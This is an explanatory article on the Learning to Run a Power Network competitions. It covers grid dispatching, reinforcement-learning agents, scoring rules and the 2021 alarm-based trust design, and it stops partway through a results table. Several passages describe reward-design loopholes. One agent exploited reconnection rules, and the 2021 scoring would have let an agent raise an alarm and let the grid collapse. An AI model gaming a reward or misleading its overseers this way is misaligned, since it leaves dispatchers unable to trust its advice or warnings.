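# Learning to Run a Power Network: the competitions and AI assistants for grid dispatchers

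## What a grid dispatcher decides and what a learned agent could propose

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs try to keep a simulated electricity grid from blacking out. RTE, the company that runs the French high-voltage grid, launched it in 2019. Researchers have since turned such programs into assistants that suggest actions to dispatchers in real control rooms. The dispatchers are still responsible for what happens on the grid, so an assistant is useful only to the extent that they can understand its suggestions and notice the bad ones.

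A transmission system operator (TSO) such as RTE carries power at roughly 100,000 to 760,000 volts from power stations and wind farms to the substations where local distribution companies take over. The dispatcher runs this grid in real time (many sources write "operator", which can also mean the company). Dispatchers work around the clock in a control centre, where they open and close switches remotely and instruct power plants to change their output. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper for the 2020 competition, lists three constraints that dispatchers must meet at all times: voltage must stay within its range, generation must match consumption, and no equipment may carry more than its thermal limit. The competition software handles the first two, so the competing programs have to manage only the third.

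### Thermal limits, cascades and the N-1 rule

The heat a current produces in a wire grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags too far, the current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. A line that stays overloaded is therefore disconnected, often by automatic protection equipment. The dispatcher usually has a little time to find a remedy before that happens.

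Disconnecting the line protects it but can overload others. Power spreads over every available path, with more of it on the paths of low resistance, so nobody can send it from a chosen plant to a chosen town. When one path disappears, its share moves to the others at once. One of those may then exceed its limit and disconnect too. Engineers call such a sequence a cascading failure.

Europe had a cascading failure on 8 January 2021. It began at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, where a heavily loaded coupler tripped. (A coupler is a switch that joins two busbars, the thick conductors inside a substation to which lines and plants attach.) The power it had carried shifted to neighbouring lines. According to the timeline in *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), from ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, a line in Serbia tripped at 14:04:48.9.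 By 14:05:08.6, less than twenty seconds later, the continental grid had split in two, and the north-western part was short of about 6.3 gigawatts. Consumers noticed little because the TSOs coordinated quickly afterwards, according to *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident of 8 January 2021* (2021), an update from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

Twenty seconds is too short for anyone to work out a remedy, so dispatchers have to prepare for failures before they happen. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any single element. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) puts this rule into law. After any one failure from a set list, the remaining elements must stay within their limits, and each TSO must simulate those failures at least every fifteen minutes. Dispatchers therefore deal with existing overloads and with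 overloads that a failure would cause, both of which are called congestion.

The rule protects only against the failures on the list. Europe's 2021 grid split happened partly because the list did not include the loss of the Ernestinovo coupler (Rajaei and Cremer, 2026, *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies*). A line at the substation was out of service as planned, and staff had not rearranged the remaining connections. Moving one other line to the second busbar would have relieved the coupler and prevented the cascade.

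### Three remedies and their prices

Moving a line like that is a remedial action, meaning any step that prevents or relieves congestion. Kelly and colleagues rank the options by cost. Switching a line in or out comes first, followed by regrouping the connections inside a substation to form two electrical nodes instead of one. Both are topology actions, and they cost almost nothing because the equipment is already there. Redispatch costs more because the TSO orders some plants to produce less and others to produce more, and pays for the change. Cutting off customers is the last resort.

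Germany spent a provisional €3.07 billion on congestion management in 2025, according to *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026), the annual account from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. About €1.18 billion went on redispatching conventional plants and €433 million on compensating the owners of curtailed wind and solar installations. Most of the rest paid for reserve power plants. ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* puts the EU's 2024 total at €4.3 billion for 60 terawatt-hours of remedial actions, or very roughly €72 per megawatt-hour.

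German law requires TSOs to use grid measures, such as topology changes, before market ones. German TSOs have software that optimises redispatch, but their staff often work out topology actions by hand, according to *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026), which draws on a project with all four companies. The manual search takes about 45 minutes of the planning process in Germany, and Belgian staff aim for under 30, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026), a paper from the grid company Elia Group and a German research centre.

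Habit and lack of time are probably part of the explanation, but caution is also justified. A grid is normally meshed, with many paths between any two points, and each split or disconnection removes some of them. Westerbeck and colleagues write that many switching actions move the grid into "less secure de-meshed states", and they found this loss of security hard to quantify.

### A worked example

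Suppose that sources of 100 MW and 60 MW feed one substation, and that two lines of equal resistance run from there to the same load. While everything hangs together electrically, the 160 MW divides evenly and each line carries 80 MW. Line 1 has a limit of 70 MW and line 2 a limit of 110 MW, so line 1 is overloaded while line 2 has room to spare. The dispatcher's options look like this:

| Action | Line 1 (limit 70) | Line 2 (limit 110) | If line 2 then fails |
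|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 MW | 80 MW | 160 MW moves to line 1 |
| Switch line 1 out | 0 MW | 160 MW | Both sources are cut off |
| Redispatch: 20 MW less here, 20 MW more from a plant beside the load | 70 MW | 70 MW | 140 MW moves to line 1 |
| Split: 100 MW source with line 1, 60 MW source with line 2 | 100 MW | 60 MW | The 60 MW source is cut off |
| Split: 100 MW source with line 2, 60 MW source with line 1 | 60 MW | 100 MW | The 100 MW source is cut off |

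Judging by the flows, the option in the last row is best. It keeps both lines within their limits with 10 MW to spare and costs nothing, whereas the redispatch would cost about €1,400 an hour at the EU average and leave line 1 exactly at its limit.

The right-hand column shows the drawback. Each source now has one way out of the substation instead of two, so losing line 2 immediately cuts off the 100 MW source. The original arrangement was no safer at full output, because the same failure would have put 160 MW on a line rated for 70 MW, and that line would presumably have tripped as well.

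The harm from the split is clearer a few hours later. Suppose the sources have dropped to 40 MW and 25 MW. With the busbars joined, each line carries 32.5 MW and can take all 65 MW if the other fails, so the substation meets N-1. If the split is still in place, line 1 carries 25 MW and line 2 carries 40 MW. Those flows look healthy on a screen, but losing line 2 would still cut off the 40 MW source. An action can therefore produce acceptable flows and still weaken security, and it can go from sensible to harmful without any further switching.

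### Too many groupings to try by hand

The example has four connections, and each can go on either of two busbars. That makes 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, or 8 once one ignores which busbar is which. In general, *n* connections allow 2^(*n*−1) groupings. Some of these make no sense. Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, remove those that leave one element alone on a busbar and those that leave sources or loads on a busbar with no line. If *m* of the *n* connections are sources or loads, the number left (for *n* above 2) is

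2^(*n*−1) − *n* − (2^*m* − 1 − *m*).

In the example, this gives 8 − 4 − 1 = 3 configurations, which are everything together and the two splits in the table. One of the three solves the problem. Rajaei and Cremer require at least two lines on each busbar after a split, so that no single line failure can isolate a busbar. This stricter rule would exclude both splits. Choosing which actions count as valid is therefore a security decision that someone makes before any program starts to learn.

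A substation with four connections is easy, but one with ten allows 512 groupings and one with twenty allows 524,288. Westerbeck and colleagues cap their list at 2²³, about 8.4 million, for any one substation and take a random sample beyond that. The 14-substation test grid that Subramanian and colleagues used has only 112 valid settings across all its substations, but these combine into more than 23 million topologies. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) counts 66,810 possible regroupings for a single move on the 36-substation grid of the later competitions. Checking each of them against the loss of each of the grid's 59 lines would take nearly four million power-flow calculations. Kelly and colleagues write that dispatchers faced with this many options typically rely on their mental model of the grid and on past experience.

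Computers can search many more options than people can, even without learning. Westerbeck and colleagues' program evaluates tens of thousands of topologies per second on graphics processors and delivers checked proposals in under fifteen minutes. Donkiewicz and colleagues compute exact optima for a simplified model of the grid, and all seven of the solutions they discussed with TSO staff passed a first assessment. Both tools are for planning ahead of real-time operation. A learned agent does the slow computation beforehand, in training, and can then answer almost instantly, but the situation has to resemble the training data.

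### How an agent learns, and why it gives no reasons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, which here means a list of measurements from the simulated grid, and it chooses an action such as a regrouping. The simulator works out the consequences and returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The agent's rule for getting from observation to action is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

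*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward one hour ahead keeps about 89% of its weight and a reward one day ahead about 6%. Looking ahead matters because a regrouping that helps now can prevent better moves later.

Subramanian and colleagues built a simple agent in a collaboration between TenneT (a Dutch TSO), Delft University of Technology and RTE. It received 324 numbers describing flows, voltages, how heavily each line was loaded and which busbar each element was connected to. A neural network with two hidden layers of 300 units turned these into 112 probabilities, one for each valid substation setting. In each round of training, the agent ran a simulated week twenty times, and the researchers adjusted the neural network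 to make the choices in the five runs with the highest reward more likely. The agent acted only when a line passed 95% of its limit.

The agent got through 965 of 1,000 test weeks, compared with 297 when the grid was left alone. The measure was generous, since the agent had between 14 and 40 attempts at each week and needed only one success. Subramanian and colleagues defend this by arguing that the agent is meant to offer suggestions for a person to verify, so only one of them has to be good. That is a reasonable standard for an assistant, but it leaves the dispatcher to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

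An agent's preferences depend on its reward, and the worked example shows how this can go wrong. In the first competition, RTE's organisers scored each moment by taking 1 minus the square of each line's loading (flow divided by limit) and adding up the results (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*). In the quiet hour, with 40 MW and 25 MW coming in, joined busbars earn 1.70 and split busbars earn 1.74, so the formula favours the split, which fails N-1. Lines never failed without warning in that competition, so nothing in such training would correct an agent's preference for the split. Subramanian and colleagues adopted the same reward and also left N-1 out of their study. Later competitions added surprise line outages, but van der Sar and colleagues still describe the simulation's basic rules as looser than the N-1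 standard that real TSOs follow.

A dispatcher who gets advice from such a network sees a substation setting and perhaps a probability. The network computes these from about 220,000 adjustable numbers. Training adjusted those numbers to increase reward and never required the network to justify its choices. A colleague could explain which line the move is meant to relieve, which failure it leaves the grid exposed to, and when to undo it, but the network's output includes none of this.

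A dispatcher can check quite a lot about a proposed action without knowing the reasons for it, by simulating the action and looking at the result. But a simulation covers only what someone has built into it, and checking takes time. Westerbeck and colleagues test their proposals with a full power-flow calculation and leave short-circuit and stability studies to the staff. They insist on an answer within fifteen minutes partly because the staff need the rest of the planning slot for this review. In a control room with a line already overloaded, there may be only a few minutes in total.

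Two questions therefore apply to every competition and every study with dispatchers. Did people understand what the proposed action would do and why it was proposed at that moment? And did they notice when the advice was wrong?

Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should reject, such as approving the split in the quiet hour because the flows look fine. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should accept, such as refusing the same split at the peak, when it is the best remedy available, and paying for redispatch. The share of suggestions that people accept can't be used to distinguish good judgement from either failure. If every suggestion is good, a dispatcher who checks each one carefully will have the same record as one who approves everything unread. Telling them apart requires a test that includes some advice the experimenters know is wrong.

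## The 2019 and 2020 competitions: keeping a simulated grid running

The first L2RPN competitions tested whether a program could keep a simulated grid running at all, which has to come before testing it as an assistant to dispatchers. No dispatcher ran the grid or judged an agent's suggestions. The closest thing to a dispatcher's involvement was in 2019, when a team called Smart Dispatcher used an operator's expertise to decide which substations its program would consider. The competitions still matter for dispatchers because the organisers later reviewed the agents' actions and, in some cases, could not tell whether anyone could have done better.

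### Why RTE set up a competition

RTE wanted to get more out of the lines it already had. Marot and colleagues wrote in their paper on the 2019 competition that new lines had become harder to finance and to get the public to accept, while wind and solar power made flows less predictable. Regrouping the connections within substations could help, but no existing solver could optimise those groupings on a large grid. Learning programs had recently beaten the best human players at Go, so reinforcement learning seemed worth a try.

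An agent that learns by trial and error can't practise on the French grid, so RTE needed a simulator. Lerousseau built the first one, pypownet, in 2018 as an intern at INRIA, a French research institute, and was already thinking about how to assist human operators. *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (Lerousseau, 2021), a student report, describes the simulator.

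The format came from Learning to Run, an earlier contest in which programs learned to make a simulated human body run. That contest had drawn machine-learning researchers to a problem in biomechanics, and RTE hoped to draw them to power grids. Marot (2020) pointed out in *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* that a shared benchmark also separates the people who design a problem from those who solve it.

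### How Grid2Op works

Grid2Op, the open-source simulator that replaced pypownet in 2020, advances in five-minute steps, so a simulated week has 2,016 of them. Every scenario comes with prepared figures for what each consumer will draw and each plant will produce. The details below follow CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the official rules page, and Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, the paper by that year's winning team. Each step goes like this:

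1. The agent receives an observation of the whole grid. It covers the flow on each line, production and consumption, the busbar to which each element connects, and how long any missing line has been out. For the 36-substation grid this makes 1,266 numbers.
2. The agent can test candidate actions with a function named *simulate*, which calculates the flows one step ahead. The calculation rests on a forecast, so it can be slightly wrong, and it gives no hint of line failures to come.
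3. The agent chooses an action or does nothing. It may regroup at most one substation and switch at most one line, and whatever it has touched then stays locked for three steps. Grid2Op treats an action that breaks these rules as doing nothing.
4. Grid2Op brings in the next production and consumption figures and solves the power-flow equations.
5. Grid2Op applies the protection rules. A line above 200% of its limit trips at once. A line above 100% trips after two or three steps (the rules page gives both figures), and the agent can't reconnect it for an hour. The flows then shift, and more lines may trip.

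The game ended if any consumer lost supply, if more than one power plant lost its connection, or if the grid broke into separate pieces. An agent could not cut off some customers to save the rest, as a real dispatcher can.

The second competition of 2020 added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, set out its rules. Once in every 24 hours, at a random time, it cuts one line for four hours, during which the agent can't reconnect it. It draws the line from a list of ten, with a probability proportional to

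ρ*ᵢ* / α*ᵢ*

where ρ*ᵢ* is the line's loading at that moment and α*ᵢ* is its average loading. A line carrying unusually much power is the likeliest target, but the lines that are always busy don't attract all the attacks.

Omnes and colleagues wanted a substitute for N-1 calculations that needed less computation. An agent trained against sudden line losses might learn to keep the grid ready for them, so nobody would have to simulate every possible failure in real time. The substitute is partial, because it covers only ten of the 59 lines, and an agent can leave the grid exposed to a failure for days without penalty if the opponent happens to cut a different line.

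### The 2019 competition

The first grid was a slightly adapted version of the IEEE 14-bus case, a standard test grid with 14 substations. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) lists 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. Agents could change only the topology. The organisers set the line limits themselves, tight enough for overloads to occur about 3% of the time if nobody acted, but loose enough for a few fixed topologies to remove 85% of those overloads between them.

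The organisers scored each moment with the formula from the quiet-hour example, in which no line can count for less than zero:

score(*t*) = Σ max(0, 1 − ρ*ᵢ*²)

A blackout cut the score for the whole scenario to zero. A line's contribution to the score couldn't fall below zero, so a line at 101% of its limit and a line at 140% both contributed nothing, and the formula gave an agent no reason to reduce an overload that it couldn't remove completely. The runner-up team, Learning_RL, trained its agent on a different reward that penalised overloads.

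About 100 people signed up, and 15 of them submitted regularly. The final test used ten secret scenarios of one to three days. According to Marot, an agent that did nothing could survive two of them, and the organisers' simple baseline programs could survive another six. Nothing the organisers had tried could survive the last two, so they didn't know whether any agent could. Three entries survived all ten.

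Two of the three came from GEIRI North America, a research centre of China's State Grid company, which won. Lan, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs*, describe the winning agent. At its core is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in situation *s*. The number stands for the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

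*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, *s*′. The highest of several uncertain estimates is often one that is too high. A double Q-network reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of weights and valuing it with another.

The network learned poorly from a random start with all 3,120 available actions, most of them pairs of one regrouping and one line switch. The team therefore made four changes:

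- They cut the list to 251 actions, made up of 155 regroupings, 19 line switches, 76 pairs and the option of doing nothing.
- They first trained the network to reproduce 40,000 examples of action values that they had generated with the simulator. They call this imitation learning, though the network was imitating a simulator and no dispatcher's decisions went into it.
- During the main training, the network nominated its ten highest-rated actions at each step, the simulator tried them, and the agent took the best.
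- In use, the agent acted only when doing nothing would leave some line above a threshold, set at 88.5% of its limit in the version they submitted.

Lan and colleagues tested each stage on 200 one-day scenarios. Doing nothing ended in a blackout in 91 of them. An agent trained only by imitation did much worse, with blackouts in 198. The main training cut the number to 7, and adding the threshold cut it to between 0 and 2, depending on where the team set it. Some of that last improvement presumably came from leaving the grid alone when it was in no danger.

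Marot and colleagues thought this design was already close to an assistant, because one part learns to propose a few actions and another checks them in a simulator before choosing. Learning_RL was the only team whose agent never checked its choices this way during the test, and that agent had ended up acting on just two substations.

The perfect scores did not carry over to longer periods. When the organisers later ran the agents on a larger batch of month-long scenarios, the winner failed 5 times, Smart Dispatcher 9 times and Learning_RL 11 times. The winner's topology tended to drift further from the original arrangement over time, and the organisers suspected this would hurt the agent's performance in long scenarios.

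### Larger grids in 2020

RTE and its partners ran two competitions in 2020, one in the spring and one from July to October. The second had a robustness track, in which agents faced the opponent, and an adaptability track, in which they faced a changing share of renewable power.

| | 2019 | Spring 2020 | Robustness track | Adaptability track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substations | 14 | 36 | 36 | 118 |
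| Lines | 20 | 59 | 59 | 186 |
| Loads | 11 | 37 | 37 | 99 |
| Generators | 5 | 22 | 22 | 62 |
| Actions | Topology | Topology | Topology and redispatch | Topology and redispatch |
| Main new difficulty | – | Grid size, planned maintenance | Daily line cuts | Renewable share from about 10% to above 30% |

The scoring changed from line margins to money. As CodaLab sets it out, while the grid is running each step costs

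[losses + 2 × redispatched energy] × price

and after a blackout every remaining step of the scenario costs

β × unserved load × price, with β > 1.

The factor of 2 is there because each redispatch involves payments to two plants. The score treats topology actions as free. The load is far larger than the losses or the redispatched energy, so the cost depends mostly on how long the agent survives.

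The organisers converted the costs to a scale on which an immediate blackout scores −100, an agent that does nothing scores 0 and an agent that finishes the scenario scores 80. Lower running costs could add up to 20 points, but nobody earned any of these in the later competition. The final score was the average over 24 separate weeks, two from each month. The formula does not include N-1 security.

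A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won in the spring. Its neural network rated the topology that an action would lead to, rather than the action itself, which kept the number of outputs manageable (van der Sar and colleagues explain the method). The agent also learned to disconnect an overloaded line before the automatic protection could, because a line that the agent had opened itself remained available for later use. Marot called this trick "smart but risky". The agent also avoided the waiting time between actions by exploiting the several ways to connect and disconnect a line.

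A dispatcher would be puzzled by advice to disconnect another line when the grid is already short of capacity. The program gives this advice partly because of the game's reconnection rules, so the advice is useful only to the extent that those rules match the real ones.

### How the later 2020 winners worked

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, a retrospective by Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), reports that more than 300 people took part in the 2020 competition. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, won both tracks with a team that had no background in power systems.

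Baidu's researchers first cut the possible actions to about 1,000. A neural network then gave each of these a probability, and the agent took the 100 most probable as its candidates. It ran every candidate through *simulate*, threw out those that broke a rule, and chose the one that left the most heavily loaded line with the lowest loading:

chosen action = the candidate that minimises max(*Iᵢ* / *Iᵢ*ᵐᵃˣ)

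Here *Iᵢ* is the predicted current on line *i* and *Iᵢ*ᵐᵃˣ is its limit.

The simulation step made training harder. The usual method works out how a small change in each weight would alter the result, but it can't trace that effect through a simulator and a choice among candidates. Zhou and colleagues used evolution strategies instead. They made many copies of the network, added a different random disturbance ε*ₖ* to the weights of each, let every copy run the grid, and recorded its total reward *Rₖ*. They then moved the weights θ towards the disturbances that had done well:

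θ ← θ + (η / *n*σ) Σ *Rₖ* ε*ₖ*

where *n* is the number of copies, σ is the size of the disturbances and η sets the length of the step. Each round took about 10,000 simulated episodes and an hour on 500 processors. The reward was simply how long the agent survived. According to the retrospective, this stage added about ten points to the team's score.

Huawei's team came second in the robustness track with a method in four stages. First, a program tried every possible action whenever the grid was in trouble, and the team kept the 208 actions that had been best at least once. An agent that tried out the actions on this list scored between 40 and 45. The team then trained a neural network to imitate that agent. The neural network scored about 40, and further training with an actor-critic method raised its score to nearly 50. In this method, an actor network chooses actions, a critic network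 estimates how much reward to expect, and training strengthens the choices that turn out better than the estimate. NARI, which L2RPN's *Competitions* page describes as China's largest vendor of power-system equipment, came third with an agent that resembled the 2019 winner.

All ten leading entries in each track ran simulations before they acted. Marot and colleagues concluded that the teams "did not totally trust" decisions from learning alone. The top teams also added fixed rules, such as doing nothing when no line is near its limit and reconnecting lines as soon as the game allows.

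### The scores

In the robustness track, Baidu scored 59.26, Huawei 46.89 and NARI 44.62. The organisers' expert system, a program with hand-written rules and no learning, scored about 25, and around 15 participants beat it. There were 9 weeks out of 24 that no agent finished, so the winner finished at most 15.

In the adaptability track, Baidu scored 51.06 (Zhou and colleagues report exactly half that, probably because they scaled the scores differently). In 7 of the 24 weeks, no agent reached the end. The runner-up scored 49.32 without machine learning. It simulated the actions on an ordered list of 200 and took a suitable one. Marot and colleagues wrote that this "sets bounds on the added value of Machine Learning" for these problems. The result also matters for control rooms, because a dispatcher could at least read through a list of 200 actions.

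Omnes and colleagues ran several agents through both 2020 competitions, without the opponent and with it:

| Agent | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, later competition | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, later competition | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| NARI, later competition | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Baidu, spring competition | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Reconnects lines and does nothing else | 25.75 | 10.76 |
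| Does nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Baidu's spring agent, which had not trained against the opponent, lost two thirds of its score. Omnes and colleagues take this as a sign that training against the opponent works, but they admit that one strong spring agent is weak evidence. The comparison is also weak because they treat the opponent as the only major difference between the two competitions, whereas van der Sar and colleagues also list redispatch as new in the later one.

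A second test was closer to the N-1 rule. At every step of the 24 test weeks, Omnes and colleagues simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines and checked whether anything overloaded before the agent could respond. They gave most of the weight to the worst cases. Baidu's later agent was clearly the best prepared. The agents from Huawei and NARI did about as well as the baseline that only reconnects lines, although their competition scores were roughly four to five times higher. Omnes and colleagues think these agents mostly repaired the damage after an attack instead of preparing for it.

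An agent could therefore score highly even if its grid was often one failure away from an overload. Repairing the damage afterwards works for an agent that can react within one five-minute step, but it is much riskier if a dispatcher has to read, check and approve each repair.

*RL2Grid (2025)*, a later benchmark, calls comparing scores between the competitions "far from trivial", because each had its own time series and customised components. Agents were also partly tuned to the competition they entered, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control (2023)* points out, and newer agents have since replaced them. Several of their ideas have lasted, however. *Learning to Run Power Networks (2026)* traces the action threshold used in later entries, and the removal of duplicate busbar arrangements, to the two winners of 2019.

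### What defeated the agents

Almost all of the nine unfinished weeks in the robustness track fell in winter, when consumption is high and lines have little spare capacity. In the adaptability track, the unfinished weeks were those with the most renewable power, at 27% and 32% of production. The agents had trained on shares of 10% to 30%, so 32% was slightly outside their training range. At least one agent finished each week with a renewable share of 17% or 22%.

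Marot and colleagues also compared how the three best agents in the robustness track behaved. More than 70% of the time, an agent regrouped one substation and then went back to doing nothing. Huawei's agent made 173 regroupings over all the scenarios and never more than five in a row. Baidu's made 299, with up to six in a row, and NARI's made 296, with sequences of up to 15 that involved as many as seven substations. The organisers guessed that operators might prefer the style of Baidu's agent, with its moderate number of substations and medium-length sequences, but didn't report asking any operators.

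In the most striking case, at six o'clock one December morning, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line that supplied much of one corner of the grid. The power moved to smaller lines, some of which overloaded, while consumption kept rising until ten. Baidu's agent, the only one to survive the attack, took 20 actions across seven substations in those four hours, some in combinations of three to five. The organisers described some of these sequences as "super-human" because, they explained, human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. The label refers to the complexity of the moves, since no dispatcher had tried the same scenario for comparison.

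A little later the opponent attacked again and the agent failed. This time the organisers thought that a human "could most probably have solved" the problem. They concluded that AI was better suited to assisting a human than to running the grid alone, and in their next competition they asked agents to warn a human when they were about to fail.

### Judging an action without an answer key

The organisers later checked whether the unfinished weeks had been feasible. Of the nine in the robustness track, four looked hard but feasible with topology actions alone, given the state of the grid when the agents failed. Three would have needed redispatch as well. The last two looked nearly impossible without tools that the game didn't offer, such as voltage control or cutting off customers. In the adaptability track, three of the seven unfinished weeks began with so many overloads that the organisers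 considered them infeasible. The organisers had chosen all of these weeks themselves, and conceded that without ground truth it is often hard to know in advance whether a scenario is feasible.

The December week is hard to judge even in hindsight. The organisers listed it as one of two nearly impossible weeks, but also wrote that a human could probably have dealt with the attack that ended it. Both statements may be true, since a human dispatcher would have had more tools than the agent, but we can't tell from either whether the agent's last actions were mistakes.

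On the small 2019 grid, the organisers could estimate the best possible result for each test scenario. They ran each scenario under thousands of topologies in parallel, then computed the best permitted path from one topology to another. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and this path scores 100, the winning agent averaged about 72 over the ten scenarios and Smart Dispatcher about 43. The method depends on a short list of hand-picked actions and on knowing the whole scenario in advance. For the 2020 grids, the retrospective calls identifying the optimal response "almost impossible" because there are so many combinations.

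This limits what anyone can learn from outcomes, so a record of accepted suggestions and later blackouts would not show who had judged well. A suggestion may have been the best one available even if the grid fails an hour after a dispatcher accepts it, and the grid may survive only because the opponent or the weather happened to hit a different line.

Baidu's agent picked each action because it gave the best result in a one-step simulation, so a dispatcher who repeats that simulation will nearly always see a good result. Repeating it can reveal a broken forecast or a programming error, but to catch a bad choice, the dispatcher has to check things the agent did not consider, such as the loss of another line or the evening peak. The dispatcher also could not review the rest of a plan, because the agent chose one action at a time. When it proposed the first move of a five-step sequence, it had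 not yet chosen the other four.

Some actions are still demonstrably wrong by standards everyone accepts, such as those that overload a line in the simulation or break N-1 when a safe alternative was available. Experimenters who test dispatchers by planting errors in the advice have to use errors of this kind, because otherwise nobody can say whether a dispatcher was right to reject the advice. It is much harder to test dispatchers with subtler errors, where an action is merely worse than some option that nobody has found.

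## The 2021 competition: agents that must warn before they fail

RTE based the 2021 competition on the idea that a dispatcher who can't easily tell a good action from a poor one would at least like to know when the agent can't handle a situation. Agents still had to keep the grid running, but they also had to raise an alarm when they were likely to fail, early enough for a person to take over. ICAPS's *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (2021), the announcement from the planning conference that hosted the competition, presented it as a step towards an assistant for human operators, "who will still be responsible for managing the grid".

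About 100 people entered the competition, which offered $13,000 in prizes. According to CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), the official competition page, the organisers ran each team's last working entry only once on the private test scenarios, so nobody could tune an agent to them.

The competition reused the 36-substation grid from 2020, with up to 20% renewable power. The opponent attacked the same ten lines as before, still about once a day on average, but less predictably. A day could now have no attacks or several, and each outage lasted between two and eight hours instead of a fixed four.

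### Three ingredients of trust

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe the thinking behind the rules. In their definition, people trust an agent if they believe it will act in their best interest and accept being vulnerable to what it does. They take the ingredients of trust from the "Trust Equation" of Charles Green, which comes from a book on professional advisers. Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, a set of slides, lists what stood for each ingredient in the competition:

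| Ingredient | What it means for an agent | What the competition used |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | It is transparent and explains its actions | The time and area given in an alarm |
| Reliability | It behaves consistently in similar situations and "knows" its limits | The operating score and the ability to warn |
| Intimacy | It contacts people about the right things and neither too much nor too little | The attention budget |

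Alarms in the competition provide very little of the explanation that credibility calls for. An alarm names one or more of three areas, which average a dozen substations each, but doesn't identify the line in trouble, the cause or a possible remedy.

Marot and colleagues chose an active approach, in which the agent interrupts the dispatcher only when its confidence is low, much as a self-driving car asks the driver to take the wheel. The alternative, which they call passive, is to attach a confidence level to every suggestion and leave the dispatcher to act on it. The researchers hoped that the active approach would make even an imperfect agent trustworthy, because the dispatcher would know when to take over and would not have to watch it constantly.

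Two dangers shaped the rules. An agent that warns all the time is useless, because people stop listening or get nothing else done. The other danger is that people who supervise a system that almost never needs them lose track of what it is doing, so when they have to step in, they don't know what the problem is or where. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop effect.

### The attention budget

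To discourage constant warnings, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget, α, which stands for the attention a dispatcher has to spare. It changes at every five-minute step *t*:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* − 1 if the agent raises an alarm

α*ₜ*₊₁ = min(3, α*ₜ* + 1.5/288) if it does not

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent can raise an alarm only if it has enough budget left. Starting from a full budget, it can raise three alarms in quick succession, but then has to wait 16 hours for the next one. It can raise at most 13 in a week.

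The attention budget is a crude model of a dispatcher. Marot and colleagues write that a relevant warning should strengthen the relationship, an irrelevant one should weaken it, and a failure without warning should do serious damage. The budget models none of these effects. Every alarm deducts 1 from the budget, and whether the warning was good or bad affects only the score. Attention also recovers at the same rate at four in the morning, during a storm and on a quiet Sunday.

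### How an alarm earned points

Marot and colleagues reasoned that a dispatcher would ideally have 35 minutes to study the situation and make an informed decision. An alarm in the last 10 minutes would come too late for any study, and one more than an hour ahead would be too vague. Each scenario therefore received an alarm score as follows:

- If the grid survived the week, the agent got 100 points.
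- If the grid failed and the agent had raised an alarm between 10 and 60 minutes earlier, the agent got 100 × (1 − |35 − *L*| / 25) × *F* points. *L* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't.
- If the grid failed without a valid alarm, the agent got −200 points.

When several alarms were valid, the best one counted. The organisers then combined the alarm score with the operating-cost score, which worked much as in 2020 and ran from −100 to 100:

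total = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating score

Under these rules, a blackout with a perfect alarm earned as many alarm points as no blackout. An agent in trouble could therefore have gained by sending an alarm and letting the grid collapse while the alarm was still valid, since trying to prevent the blackout might only have delayed it until there was no valid alarm. The blackout would still have reduced the agent's operating score, which weakened this incentive, and Marot and colleagues found no sign that the leading agents had used the tactic.

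The rules also did not directly penalize false alarms. An agent that survived the week got its 100 points no matter how many alarms it had raised. A false alarm did harm only if it used up budget that the agent needed to warn of a later failure.

### The results

These were the five best entries:

| Team | Total | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
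| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
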